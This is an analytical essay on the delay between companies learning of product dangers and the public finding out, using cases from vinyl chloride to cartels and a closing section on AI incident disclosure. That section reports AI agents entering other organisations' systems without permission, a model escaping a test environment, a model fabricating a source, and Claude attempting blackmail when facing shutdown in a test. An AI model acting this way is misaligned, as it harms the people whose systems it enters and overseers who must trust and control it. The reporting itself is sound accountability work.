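The evidence on cancer came from Italy. In 1970 P. L. Viola told a congress in Houston that rats had developed tumours after breathing vinyl chloride at 30,000 parts per million, 60 times the exposure limit. European manufacturers then helped to pay for Cesare Maltoni, a cancer researcher in Bologna, to test lower doses. On 14 November 1972 the manufacturers told American companies in Washington that he had found liver and kidney cancers at 250 parts per million, half the limit. The Americans had signed an agreement to keep the research secret. *Vinyl chloride*, by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues, describes how a representative of the British company ICI insisted on clearing the tables of notepaper before he would discuss the research.

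In January 1973 a US government institute ordered the industry to hand over everything relevant to the hazards of vinyl chloride. Maltoni presented his early results at a conference in Bologna that April, but regulators do not seem to have noticed. In July industry representatives met officials from the institute and mentioned Viola's rat experiment, which used a dose far above anything allowed in a factory, but did not mention Maltoni's results.

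John Creech, a doctor who examined workers for Goodrich, identified four workers at the company's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, who had died of angiosarcoma of the liver between 1968 and 1973. Goodrich told the government on 22 January 1974 and the press the next day, but it announced only three of the deaths.

Four deaths were enough because the disease was so rare. The United States had about 25 cases a year in a population of roughly 200 million, or one for every 8 million people. The plant had several hundred workers. If it had 500, they lived 3,000 person-years in the six years, and the expected number of cases was

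3,000 ÷ 8,000,000 ≈ 0.0004

Four cases were about 10,000 times the expected number. A doctor who had seen four men with ordinary lung cancer could not have been nearly as sure of the cause.

According to Falk and Steenland (1998), in *Vinyl Chloride and Polyvinyl Chloride*, vinyl chloride had seemed relatively innocuous until Goodrich's announcement made it known as a cause of fatal cancer. Officials held a hearing within a month, then cut the exposure limit to 50 parts per million in April 1974 and to 1 part per million a year later. The industry had predicted that compliance would cost up to $90 billion, but a later analysis put the cost at $278 million.

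The 14-month delay becomes five months if Maltoni's talk counts as good public evidence. It was short largely because factories had made PVC since the 1930s, so the first workers were already dying when Maltoni's rats developed the same cancer. In a newer industry, the companies might have had the animal results for twenty years before a doctor like Creech saw a patient. Proof of the secrecy took much longer to emerge. In 2002, 30 years after the meeting in Washington, the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner described the agreement in a book based on company papers.

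Even after the announcement, the way deaths were counted could hide the harm. An industry study found that vinyl workers died at only 75 per cent of the rate for all American men. But workers are usually healthier than the general population, which includes people too ill to work. The study also included people hired only a year or two earlier and, according to government experts, missed about three-quarters of those with the longest exposure. Soffritti and colleagues report that Joseph Wagoner counted only workers with more than 15 years' exposure and found 57 per cent more cancer deaths than expected.

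### Volkswagen and Theranos

By 2006 Volkswagen engineers knew that their new diesel engine could not meet American limits on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. They designed software that recognised official laboratory tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. The controls did much less on the road.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars in ordinary driving. The council expected the American models to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. The researchers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them around California. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

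The report on the road tests appeared in May 2014 without naming the car models. Regulators repeated the tests and rejected Volkswagen's technical explanations, and the company admitted the deception in September 2015. The cars had already harmed people by then. Researchers later estimated that the cars caused a few dozen early deaths in the United States, but nobody can say who those people were. Without the road tests, their doctors would have had no reason to suspect a particular make of car.

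Theranos, a Californian start-up, claimed to run many blood tests on a few drops from a finger. It began selling the tests in Walgreens pharmacies in September 2013, although its laboratory director had warned that the laboratory was not ready. In 2014 an employee, Tyler Shultz, complained to New York health officials about how the company checked its tests' accuracy. Erika Cheung, a former employee, wrote to the federal laboratory regulator in September 2015. The next month, John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal published his first article on the company, after speaking to former employees.

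Inspectors found conditions that put patients in immediate danger, and Theranos voided two years of results from its own machines. Patients had received wrong results before the article appeared, but most had no way of knowing. Someone who gets a false reading may take the wrong medicine or worry for weeks without suspecting the machine. The first visible victims appeared after employees had exposed the tests.

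### Citicorp Center

Citicorp Center is a 59-storey tower in Manhattan that stands on four columns, one at the middle of each side. In June 1978, a year after its completion, a student's question led the structural engineer, William LeMessurier, to recalculate the effect of wind blowing diagonally across a corner. Such a wind increased the strain on some of the steel braces by 40 per cent. He had also recently learned that the builders had bolted the joints between the braces instead of welding them.

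Morgenstern (1995), in *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis*, explains why the bolts made this much worse. Wind pulls a joint apart while the building's weight presses it together, so the bolts have to resist only the difference. If the wind pulls with 100 units of force and the weight presses with 75, the bolts carry 25. In a diagonal wind the pull rises to 140 but the weight still presses with 75, so the bolts carry 65. A 40 per cent increase in the pull therefore increases the load on the bolts by 160 per cent.

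LeMessurier estimated that a storm strong enough to bring down the tower would come about once every 16 years. A device at the top reduced swaying, and if it kept its electricity during a storm, only a stronger storm, expected once every 55 years, would bring the tower down. He told the bank on 2 August and city officials on 8 August.

The bank's press release of 8 August said that the engineers "have assured us that there is no danger", and the city's acting building commissioner also reassured reporters. The next evening a strike closed New York's main newspapers just as LeMessurier was about to return a call from the Times. Welders strengthened the joints at night until October. The Red Cross and the police had plans to evacuate the building and the streets around it. On 1 September a hurricane seemed to be heading for the city before it veered out to sea.

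The story was not published until May 1995. According to 99% Invisible's *Structural Integrity*, Morgenstern had overheard someone telling it at a party. Nobody was hurt. Everyone who had to approve or pay for the repairs knew about the fault within about two weeks of LeMessurier confirming it, but the people who worked in the tower kept going in without knowing they might have to evacuate.

Morgenstern found only heroes in the affair, and he relied heavily on LeMessurier's account. LeMessurier described a telephone conversation with the student in detail, but the student, later identified as Diane Hartley, never spoke to him. ENR's *Book Review* reports that a newer history by Michael Greenburg, who used LeMessurier's private file, presents the motives behind the scenes less flatteringly. Even so, LeMessurier could have kept quiet, and he considered it. Arthur Nusbaum, the project manager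 for the repairs, approved of the officials' gentle reaction: "If you're gonna kill a guy like LeMessurier, why should anybody ever talk?"

### What helps a danger come out early

Outsiders can find a danger before its victims do if they can test the product themselves. They could buy Volkswagens, ignition switches and leaded gasoline without asking the manufacturer, but this did not guarantee that they would find the danger quickly. Volkswagen had sold the cars for about five years before the West Virginia researchers tested them, and Clair Patterson published his estimates of lead in the body more than forty years after leaded gasoline went on sale.

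Investigators also need to know what a normal result would be. The law set a limit for nitrogen oxides, so the Volkswagens' readings were obviously too high. Mark Hood could compare the old GM switch with a new one and with the company's own specification. Carreyrou had his blood tested by Theranos and by a conventional laboratory, and the results differed. Robert Kehoe had no uncontaminated human body for comparison, so he mistook a high level of lead for a natural one. Having a reliable expected value seems to explain more of the difference in how quickly dangers became public than having access to the product does.

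An employee or contractor who understands the danger can sometimes do without either. LeMessurier could go to a bank that had the money and a strong reason to repair its building. The Theranos employees eventually found a reporter and a regulator who took them seriously, though Shultz's complaint in 2014 had not stopped the tests. Boeing had an official channel, through employees who checked designs for the FAA, but none of them told the agency about the test pilot's slow reaction. Creech had more success because he reported several deaths from a very rare cancer to Goodrich.

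In the Citicorp case, an insider, LeMessurier, spoke up, but nothing would have helped the public find out. The public could not measure the bolts, and everyone he told had a reason to avoid a panic. The three cases without a visible victim show that such dangers can still become public. They did not clearly do so sooner, since Volkswagen's took longer than vinyl chloride's.

### "Late lessons from early warnings"

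The European Environment Agency's two collections contain many more cases, but their dates relate to a slightly different question. For the first collection, published in 2001, the editors asked each author when the first credible scientific early warning appeared, and when regulators and others took their main actions or failed to act. *Twelve late lessons*, the concluding chapter, reports that the gap between warning and action was usually many years or decades, and in some cases more than a century.

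That gap runs from a warning, inside or outside the company, to action, so it includes years when the danger was already public. For asbestos in Britain, it began with Lucy Deane's report of 1898. The next year, a patient told Montague Murray, a London doctor, that ten people had been working in his section of the factory when he started and he was the only survivor, but nobody checked his account. Britain introduced its first asbestos dust rules in 1931, 33 years after Deane's report, and according to Gee and Greenberg there were only two prosecutions under them by 1968.

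The 2001 editors found that adequate information often existed well before regulators acted, but either did not reach the right people or did not persuade them. They call this "institutional ignorance" and distinguish it from cases in which nobody in society knew. Maltoni's talk in Bologna is a good example of institutional ignorance. Publication makes a company's findings available, but they may still go unread.

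Some cases in the 2013 volume resemble that of vinyl chloride but developed more slowly. By 1961 laboratory experiments had shown that the pesticide DBCP shrank the testicles of rodents and damaged their sperm, but manufacturers still sold it widely. Sixteen years later, in 1977, workers at a plant that made DBCP became worried because they could not father children, and a government study found that many had few sperm or none. The workers noticed the pattern themselves because colleagues of the same age can recognise infertility in one another.

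At Minamata in Japan, action came slowly even after there were visible victims. Doctors officially identified the disease there in 1956 and traced it to eating fish poisoned by waste from the chemical company Chisso. Chisso knew it was discharging methylmercury and obstructed research. The government accepted that methylmercury was the cause only after Chisso stopped using the process responsible in 1968.

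The ozone layer is an exception. In 1974, before anyone had measured the damage, scientists proposed a chemical mechanism by which chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in products such as spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In 1987, two years after the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica, governments agreed on a treaty to phase out the gases.

*Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists 12 events or types of event that activists used to press for new rules. It was compiled by AI Impacts, a research group that looks to older technologies for lessons about AI. It rates the harm as "none" for only one entry, the cloning of Dolly the sheep, and describes the harm from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as too small to measure. The group checked some entries only lightly, and most of the events were public rather than concealed. The list suggests that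 even a well-publicised danger usually attracts a political response after somebody has been hurt.

Both European collections contain mostly cases that went badly, and the European Environment Agency called them "well-known hazards" in its preface to the first. Authors in the second volume had often been involved in the subjects they wrote about. The agency also noted that researchers know less about the inner workings of most industries than about those of the tobacco industry. Many of its cases therefore have no firm date for when the industry knew of the danger, so nobody can calculate how long the warning was delayed.

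The second volume includes a review of 88 alleged false alarms, cases in which critics said that governments had regulated something harmless. The review is relevant because waiting for victims might be reasonable if early warnings were usually wrong. The European Environment Agency reports that only four of the cases were false alarms: the response to swine flu in the United States in 1976, and restrictions on saccharin, irradiated food and maize thought vulnerable to a leaf disease. Most of the rest involved real or still uncertain risks, or warnings that had never led to regulation.

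The agency concludes that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but its count supports only the narrower claim that critics often call a warning false when it is true or still unsettled. The count began with a list of complaints about regulation, so it does not give the share of all early warnings that turn out to be wrong. Mistakes can also do harm, as when the swine flu response caused some deaths and took resources away from other health threats.

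## Concealment that was never found, and what it does to the averages

This report can only describe cases that became public, so it cannot show whether the truth always comes out. From outside, a danger that a company hid successfully looks just like one that never existed. If the writer who overheard the story of Citicorp Center at a party had stayed home, people might still think the tower never had a problem.

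*Survivorship bias* is the error of treating the cases that came to light as representative of all cases. It makes every secret seem to come out. It also distorts estimates of how long that takes, and this second error is harder to notice.

### A 2 per cent chance each year

Suppose that 1,000 companies each began to hide a danger 40 years ago, and that every secret has a 2 per cent chance of coming out each year, however old it is. The time T that a secret lasts then follows an exponential distribution, in which the chance of lasting longer than t years is

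P(T > t) = e^(−0.02t)

and the mean is 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 years. After 40 years the formula gives e^(−0.8), or 0.45. About 450 of the secrets are still safe and 550 (55 per cent) have come out.

The average delay among those 550 follows from the true mean. Because the yearly chance never changes, the 450 surviving secrets will last another 50 years on average, or 90 in all. If m is the average for the secrets already out, then

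0.55 × m + 0.45 × 90 = 50

which makes m about 17 years. A historian who dated all 550 known cases perfectly would therefore get an average only a third of the true one. The table repeats the calculation for other yearly chances.

| Yearly chance of disclosure | True mean delay | Share out after 40 years | Mean delay among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 98% | 9.3 years |
| 5% | 20 years | 86% | 13.7 years |
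| 2% | 50 years | 55% | 17.4 years |
| 1% | 100 years | 33% | 18.7 years |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 18% | 19.3 years |

The true mean doubles between the last two rows, but the average a historian can observe rises by about seven months. The observed average can never exceed 20 years, half the 40-year period, because a rare event is about equally likely to fall in any of those years.

Some secrets may have no chance of coming out, perhaps because the company shredded the papers or the illness is so common that nobody would look for a cause. If that is true of half the 1,000, about 275 are public by now, and their average delay is still 17 years. But the full 1,000 have no finite average delay, because half the delays never end. Only someone who knew there were 1,000 secrets to begin with could tell this case from one in which every secret can come out.

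Evidence can also disappear gradually. If each remaining secret has a 2 per cent chance a year of coming out and a 2 per cent chance of losing its last evidence, half will eventually come out. Those that do will take 25 years on average, even if a historian can wait for ever, because the secrets that would have taken longest to come out are the most likely to lose their evidence first.

In practice, the chance of exposure changes over time. The 737 MAX's flaw was unlikely to come out until an aircraft crashed, and then almost certain to. If the danger is a slow disease, exposure becomes more likely after twenty or thirty years, when patients appear. The example shows how far an average can mislead, but it is not an estimate of the true delay for any industry.

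### What makes a case famous

The proof delays for cigarettes, PFOA and Exxon were all over 30 years, well above 17 years. One reason is that people choose which cases to write about. Most cases in the two European collections are what Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* calls "false negatives", in which early warnings existed but nobody acted to prevent the harm. Historians have little to write about when a firm finds that its heaters can catch fire, tells customers the same week and takes the heaters back.

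Suppose historians favour long delays, so that a secret kept for 30 years is three times as likely to get a book as one kept for 10. In the example with a 2 per cent yearly chance of exposure, the average delay in the books rises from 17 to about 25 years, which is still half the true mean. With a yearly chance of 10 per cent, the same preference produces an average of about 17 years, when the true mean is 10. The published average can therefore be too short or too long, depending on how quickly secrets leak. Case histories averaging 17 years could come from secrets that leak slowly, if historians have no preference for long delays, or from secrets that leak quickly, if they do.

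Choosing cases by their number of victims has a similar effect, at least where people go on using the product throughout the delay.

Danger signs that proved false are missing too. If a laboratory reports tumours in rats and nobody can reproduce the result, no workers fall ill and nobody sues, so the report stays in the files. Suppose that a company sees 100 alarming results and 10 of them are real. A historian who begins with those 10 finds that every alarm was justified, but the manager who had to act saw all 100 and could not yet tell which were real. It may have been sensible to wait a few months and repeat the test, but it is much harder to excuse waiting until somebody sues, as DuPont did.

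Nobody knows what share of danger signs inside companies turn out to be false. The European review of alleged false alarms does not provide that figure, because it would have missed a worrying test result that a firm's own engineers checked and dismissed.

### Choosing the worst page

Even within the cases that became public, the best-known documents are a selected sample. The argument over Sumner Simpson's 6,000 documents was mostly about three letters from a single autumn. Merrell Williams copied his pages while a law firm was paying him to find the papers that could hurt Brown & Williamson most.

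A search of a large set of company files will almost always turn up something alarming. If a firm's staff write 10,000 safety memos, and one in 500 sounds alarming even though the product is sound, an opponent with the right to search will find 20 alarming memos. To judge how much such a memo proves, one would need to know how often similar memos turn up at firms whose products are safe, but few people sue those firms for their files. A memo that describes a specific danger is stronger evidence than a general expression of worry, which could come from almost any company. When Boeing engineers asked in June 2016 about false sensor readings and repeated activation, they described much of the accident that followed, and they are unlikely to have done so by chance.

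Hindsight makes the chosen document look even clearer, and it can change the date when a company is judged to have known of a danger, as when a historian dates Boeing's knowledge from the 2012 simulator test instead of the 2016 emails. Looking at what people did as well as what they wrote is a partial safeguard. DuPont moved women out of the C8 area in 1981, which shows that its managers took the danger seriously, however one interprets the tone of their memos.

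Missing papers cause the opposite error, since somebody may have destroyed the earliest document, and a negotiated date can cause it too. Harrington and Wei explain in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us about the Duration of All Cartels?* that the official start of a price-fixing conspiracy is probably too late, because it is usually either the earliest date for which evidence exists or one that the accused firms negotiated with the authorities. The spring 2012 date in GM's agreement with prosecutors may be an example, because the state trooper's report had reached the company in 2007.

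### Arthur Andersen's clients

Researchers have tried to measure how much misconduct stays hidden, though mostly in finance and price-fixing. The best opportunity came in late 2001, when Enron's collapse ruined its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, while reporters and investors checked them for similar frauds. The economists who had earlier studied who first exposes corporate fraud used this sudden scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally goes undetected.

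They compared 353 large companies that Andersen had audited with 2,404 that it had not. They counted misconduct that began before 30 November 2001, when nobody could have foreseen the scrutiny, and came to light by the end of 2003. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and if the scrutiny exposed everything they had hidden, then

share normally detected = exposure rate at other companies ÷ exposure rate at Andersen's former clients

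For example, if 1 per cent of ordinary companies and 3 per cent of Andersen's former clients were caught cheating, normal scrutiny was finding a third of the cheats.

The ratio was 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed, 0.34 for corrected accounts (leaving out clerical errors), 0.47 for shareholder fraud suits and 0.52 for cases that the SEC pursued. The economists' best estimate, 0.33 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), combines the first two categories, which a new auditor is most likely to catch. It implies that about 10 per cent of large American companies were committing securities fraud in an average year, three times the share that came to light. Companies nearly always settled, so the cases remain allegations.

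The first assumption holds up fairly well. On eight measures of misconduct or suspicious accounts from 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other auditors' clients. The second is almost certainly false, since no scrutiny finds everything. This means even more fraud stayed hidden than the estimate implies, so a third is better read as an upper limit.

From 2004 to 2006 the two groups had similar rates of exposure. If the scrutiny had only brought forward discoveries that would have happened anyway, Andersen's former clients should have had a lower rate in those years. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that the truth always comes out, although hidden frauds could still emerge after 2006. The numbers are also small, with only 21 frauds in the auditors' category.

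The figure of a third does not carry over to dangerous products. No outsider inspects every manufacturer's safety files each year as an auditor inspects its accounts, so no similar event could send new inspectors into hundreds of firms more or less at random. Minnesota's lawsuit multiplied the pages that Brown & Williamson had to produce, but people already suspected cigarette companies, so this was not a random check. Hidden dangers should be harder to find than false accounts because there is no yearly inspection, but easier because customers get sick, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

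### What companies record about themselves

A researcher could avoid these assumptions by reading a company's own list of its misconduct. Soltes (2019) did this in *The frequency of corporate misconduct*, using confidential records from several large multinationals. On average, each company had confirmed more than two cases a week. Public enforcement data would suggest about one case per company every four years and four months, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week*. At two cases a week, a company would confirm about 450 cases in that period.

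That ratio overstates how much misconduct stays hidden if many of the internal cases were too small to interest a prosecutor, or if one prosecution covers conduct that a company would log as dozens of incidents. Soltes still maintains that the public figures greatly understate serious misconduct. The comparison also assumes that companies willing to open their records resemble the rest.

The method would suit product dangers better than the Andersen comparison would, because danger signs are by definition inside a company. But it would count only what staff had recognised as a danger. GM's engineers treated a key that slipped out of position as a customer satisfaction issue, so a researcher counting safety problems in 2005 might have missed it.

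The nearest thing to such a count for product dangers is the batch of about 11,000 late reports that chemical companies sent EPA when it offered reduced penalties in 1991. They made up roughly four-fifths of all the reports the agency then held. The batch may not show exactly how much had gone unreported, because companies may have held back some reports they owed, and cautious company lawyers probably sent in doubtful studies to be safe. Even so, the figure suggests that thousands of possible danger signs had stayed in company files without causing a scandal.

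### Counting cartels

A *cartel* is a group of firms that agree to fix prices or divide up customers instead of competing. Cartels are usually secret because most countries forbid them. In *Price Fixing*, Bryant and Eckard (1991) looked at how long known American conspiracies had lasted, using 184 convictions between 1961 and 1988. They estimated that federal authorities had at most a 13 to 17 per cent chance of indicting a given conspiracy in any one year.

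Later writers have mistakenly cited this figure as the share of cartels that authorities ever catch. Harrington and Wei point out that a cartel can also end because its members fall out, so the length of known cartels shows only the combined chance that one will end. They put that chance at 17 per cent a year for American cartels formed between 1960 and 1985. About 12 per cent of cartels escape for good if discovery accounts for 15 of those 17 points, and about 88 per cent do if it accounts for only 2. The lengths of the known cartels fit both possibilities equally well. Likewise, the average delay among exposed dangers doesn't show how many are never exposed.

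Harrington and Wei reach a more reassuring result on timing. The 224 cartels they studied had lasted 5.8 years on average, which they judged to be within about 15 per cent of the average for all cartels. If every cartel faces the same chances of collapse and discovery, the discovered ones are a fair sample, even though discovery cuts them short. If cartels differ mainly in how unstable they are, the sample average is too high, because the unstable ones collapse before anyone discovers them. It is too low if they differ mainly in how easy they are to discover, because the easily discovered ones end early and are overrepresented in the sample.

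This does not contradict the example in which the average fell from 50 years to 17. At 17 per cent a year, most cartels end within a few years, whether through collapse or discovery, so a study covering several decades can record even the long ones. But a company can conceal a product danger for as long as it has a reason to keep quiet.

*A tip of the iceberg?* (Ormosi, 2011) estimates the chance that the European Commission catches an offending firm, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose somebody catches 100 fish, marks them and puts them back. If the next catch includes 10 of the marked fish, each fish had about a one in ten chance of being caught that time. Ormosi applied the same reasoning to 492 firms, 94 of them repeat offenders, in 110 cases up to 2005. The estimated chance of detection stayed below 20 per cent in most years and was often below 10 per cent. Ormosi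 later extended the data to 2009, covering 588 firms, and found a similar result.

These are yearly chances too. A firm that ran a 15 per cent risk every year for five years would have a 56 per cent chance of detection. The method assumes that firms the Commission has caught before resemble the others. Firms that it never catches are probably better at hiding, so the estimate is a ceiling, like the one from Andersen's clients. The method also needs many repeat offenders. GM appears in this history over leaded gasoline, car roofs and ignition switches, but three such different dangers in about ninety years are far too few for an estimate.

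Davies and Ormosi used simulations to estimate the harm from cartels rather than the number of cartels. Even on cautious assumptions, undetected cartels did at least twice as much harm as detected ones.

Cartels were legal in Finland until the early 1990s and many joined a government register, which gives a rare view of cartels that had no need to hide. In *Cartels Uncovered*, Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen studied 193 Finnish manufacturing industries from 1951 to 1990. The register showed at least one nationwide cartel in 134 of them, but nobody knew whether the other 59 had ever had one. The researchers used the years in which an industry's status was known to estimate how often cartels formed and ended, then inferred what had probably happened in the years when it was unknown. They concluded that nearly every industry had a cartel by the end of the 1980s.

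The method relies on the register's inquiries having been fairly random, and a historian of the register found that they were. If officials had looked mainly where they expected cartels, the known industries would be a poor guide to the unknown ones. The result also describes a country without a ban on cartels, so it shows how common they become when firms have little to fear, but not how many survive in secret under threat of prosecution. Product dangers have no comparable period, because no country has kept a general register where companies could list worrying test results without consequences.

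### The direction of the total error

Case histories overstate the share of concealed dangers that come out, because they include only the ones that did. The studies of fraud and cartels suggest that the error is large, but none of their percentages applies directly to products. The 19 per cent chance of punishment in the DuPont calculation can't be used to estimate the share either, because it is a break-even point for one company that was caught.

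Whether the famous cases overstate or understate the typical delay depends on which companies the average is meant to cover. For all companies that find a sign of danger, the average from the famous cases is almost certainly too long, because it leaves out firms that reported at once and signs that came to nothing. It is probably too short for companies that decide to keep quiet, because it also leaves out secrets that have never been found. Historians' preference for cases with long delays offsets only some of that second error. The second judgement is also less certain, because it assumes that dangerous products stay hidden at least roughly as well as fraud does.

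Secrets that were never found affect the proof delay more than the warning delay. Outsiders can discover that a solvent damages the liver without seeing its maker's own tests. The danger is then public, and people can protect themselves, even if nobody ever learns that the company knew.

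## What the industrial record suggests about the timing of AI warnings

In November 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, urged AI companies to be open about the risks of their products, warning that they could otherwise repeat the mistakes of cigarette and opioid makers, according to Madhyamam's *Anthropic CEO warns AI industry against repeating tobacco and opioid playbook*. He also argued for regulation of his own industry. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies were making the decisions about AI.

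Writers outside the industry draw other conclusions from the same history. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) argues that governments should not wait for clear proof of harm, because AI companies do much of the safety research and have become more secretive about the results. *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* (Meyer, 2026) argues that courts should ask what AI executives knew, and when. Meyer points out that the case against the cigarette companies depended on what their executives had hidden, not on how a cigarette works.

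*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI with PFAS, the family of chemicals that includes PFOA, because some of AI's harm may build up slowly, as when hiring software ranks certain applicants a little lower each time. The essay also cites Jonathan Zittrain, who likened AI to asbestos because it is useful, hidden everywhere and hard to clean up. His comparison is about removal rather than secrecy. The essay warns that choosing an analogy for AI also means taking a position on who should control it.

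In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, argues that AI companies are doing the opposite of what cigarette companies did. He says older industries answered evidence of present harm by asking for more research, while AI executives talk about catastrophes that may happen one day. In his view, this makes existing problems such as discrimination look small and makes the companies look like the only ones who can control their inventions. He notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in March 2023 and then did not pause. He has no internal document showing a plan, and thinks the executives more likely noticed that the message worked.

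Amodei has faced a similar charge. He replied in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* that people can already verify some of his claims, while others depend on the future.

Kayser-Bril's argument is about general warnings, which a company can issue while keeping quiet about particular events. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Yet the complaint alleges that in 2026 OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its own systems had escaped from a test environment.

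AI developers have also published some unflattering results without being forced to. Anthropic reported that its model Claude, facing shutdown in a test set at a fictional company, tried to blackmail an employee. It also reported that almost all the popular models it tested from other companies did the same. None of the asbestos or cigarette companies volunteered anything comparable.

### The first intervals

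In 2026, outsiders could date several AI incidents for the first time. In most of them, *agents* (AI systems that carry out computer tasks with little supervision) had entered or written to other people's systems without permission.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it became public | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge shooting (OpenAI) | 10 February 2026 | Closed the killer's account in June 2025 | February 2026 | The press |
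| Anthropic's test breaches | From April 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Posts on a German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring 2026 | Before September | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 9–13 July 2026 | Early signs in late May, connection made on 20 July | 16 July (the breach), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

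The Medicare dates come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament on 23 November. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending had reached non-public parts of a statistics service. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the government say there is no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

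The dates of the breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The dates for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI reported similar incidents months after they happened.

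### Late detection and late disclosure

A company may be late because it does not know what its system has done, or because it knows and has not said so. The Medicare case involved both:

54 days to detect + 29 days to tell the agency + 14 days to reach the public = 97 days

The first figure depends on when OpenAI noticed the breach. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, but may have found it earlier. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* gives both July and mid-August as the time of discovery, and describes the wait after discovery as the more serious delay. If the August date is right, OpenAI took longer to detect the breach than it then took to disclose it.

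OpenAI was only partly responsible for the last 14 days. It sent its email to an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Officials rated the incident "low" in impact, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after the email. The agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without "mutual agreement".

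An AI incident can go unnoticed for months. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published reports on six cases of *misalignment*, in which a model acts against its makers' intentions. In one, from October 2025, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives 25 May 2026 as the date OpenAI discovered that case, about seven months after it happened and nearly four months before OpenAI published it. OpenAI discovered two of the other cases on 9 July and 9 August, 69 and 38 days before publishing them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal, because it often waited to report several together.

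In the Hugging Face breach, as at GM, the problem was scattered knowledge. An OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not realise what that meant. OpenAI made its public admission on 21 July, about eight weeks after the first sign and one day after staff connected the agents to the breach. California's complaint says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In its own account, OpenAI says it learned from an internal security alert on 19 July.

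A legal deadline can speed up disclosure but may do little to speed up detection. OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident, and that the reports go to officials, not the public. A company that monitors its models badly will therefore have fewer deadlines to meet. The posts on the German wiki did not clearly fit any of the code's categories. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events.

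### Why graver findings could take longer

Most of these AI incidents became public within a few months, whereas GM took about 20 months to announce a recall after its engineers traced the airbag failures to the switch. But several features of the AI incidents made them unusually likely to become public.

OpenAI's agents left evidence on other people's computers. Hugging Face detected the break-in and announced it before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents. But if a company's private test shows that an unreleased model can deceive its supervisors, outsiders have no breach to investigate.

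The admissions also did relatively little damage to business. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could say that it had found no sign of access to personal records. A finding that a model was too dangerous to release could cost a developer months of sales, so the developer would have much more to gain from silence.

The table includes only incidents that became public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by 16 November but had told investigators of more than 80. These were events that the company itself reported during testing, not 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim. If the two counts cover the same kind of event, at most about a third were public. More than half the incidents would then still have been unpublished, so the typical delay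 would be unknown, however short the delays were for those 27.

Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had reported them. Reuters found that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki posts and chosen not to disclose them. OpenAI said the posts were not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described.

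The only case in the table with deaths also has the longest known wait. In June 2025 OpenAI closed an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar for breaking its rules on violent content. Meyer cites a Wall Street Journal report that staff were alarmed and recommended that the company intervene. OpenAI decided the material did not show an imminent and credible risk, its threshold for telling the police. Eight months later Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and the public learned of the account only afterward. The warning may have been less clear than it looks in hindsight, since outsiders do not know how many similar accounts OpenAI closed without violence following. It was also a warning about one user rather than a test result about the product.

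### What lawsuits have produced

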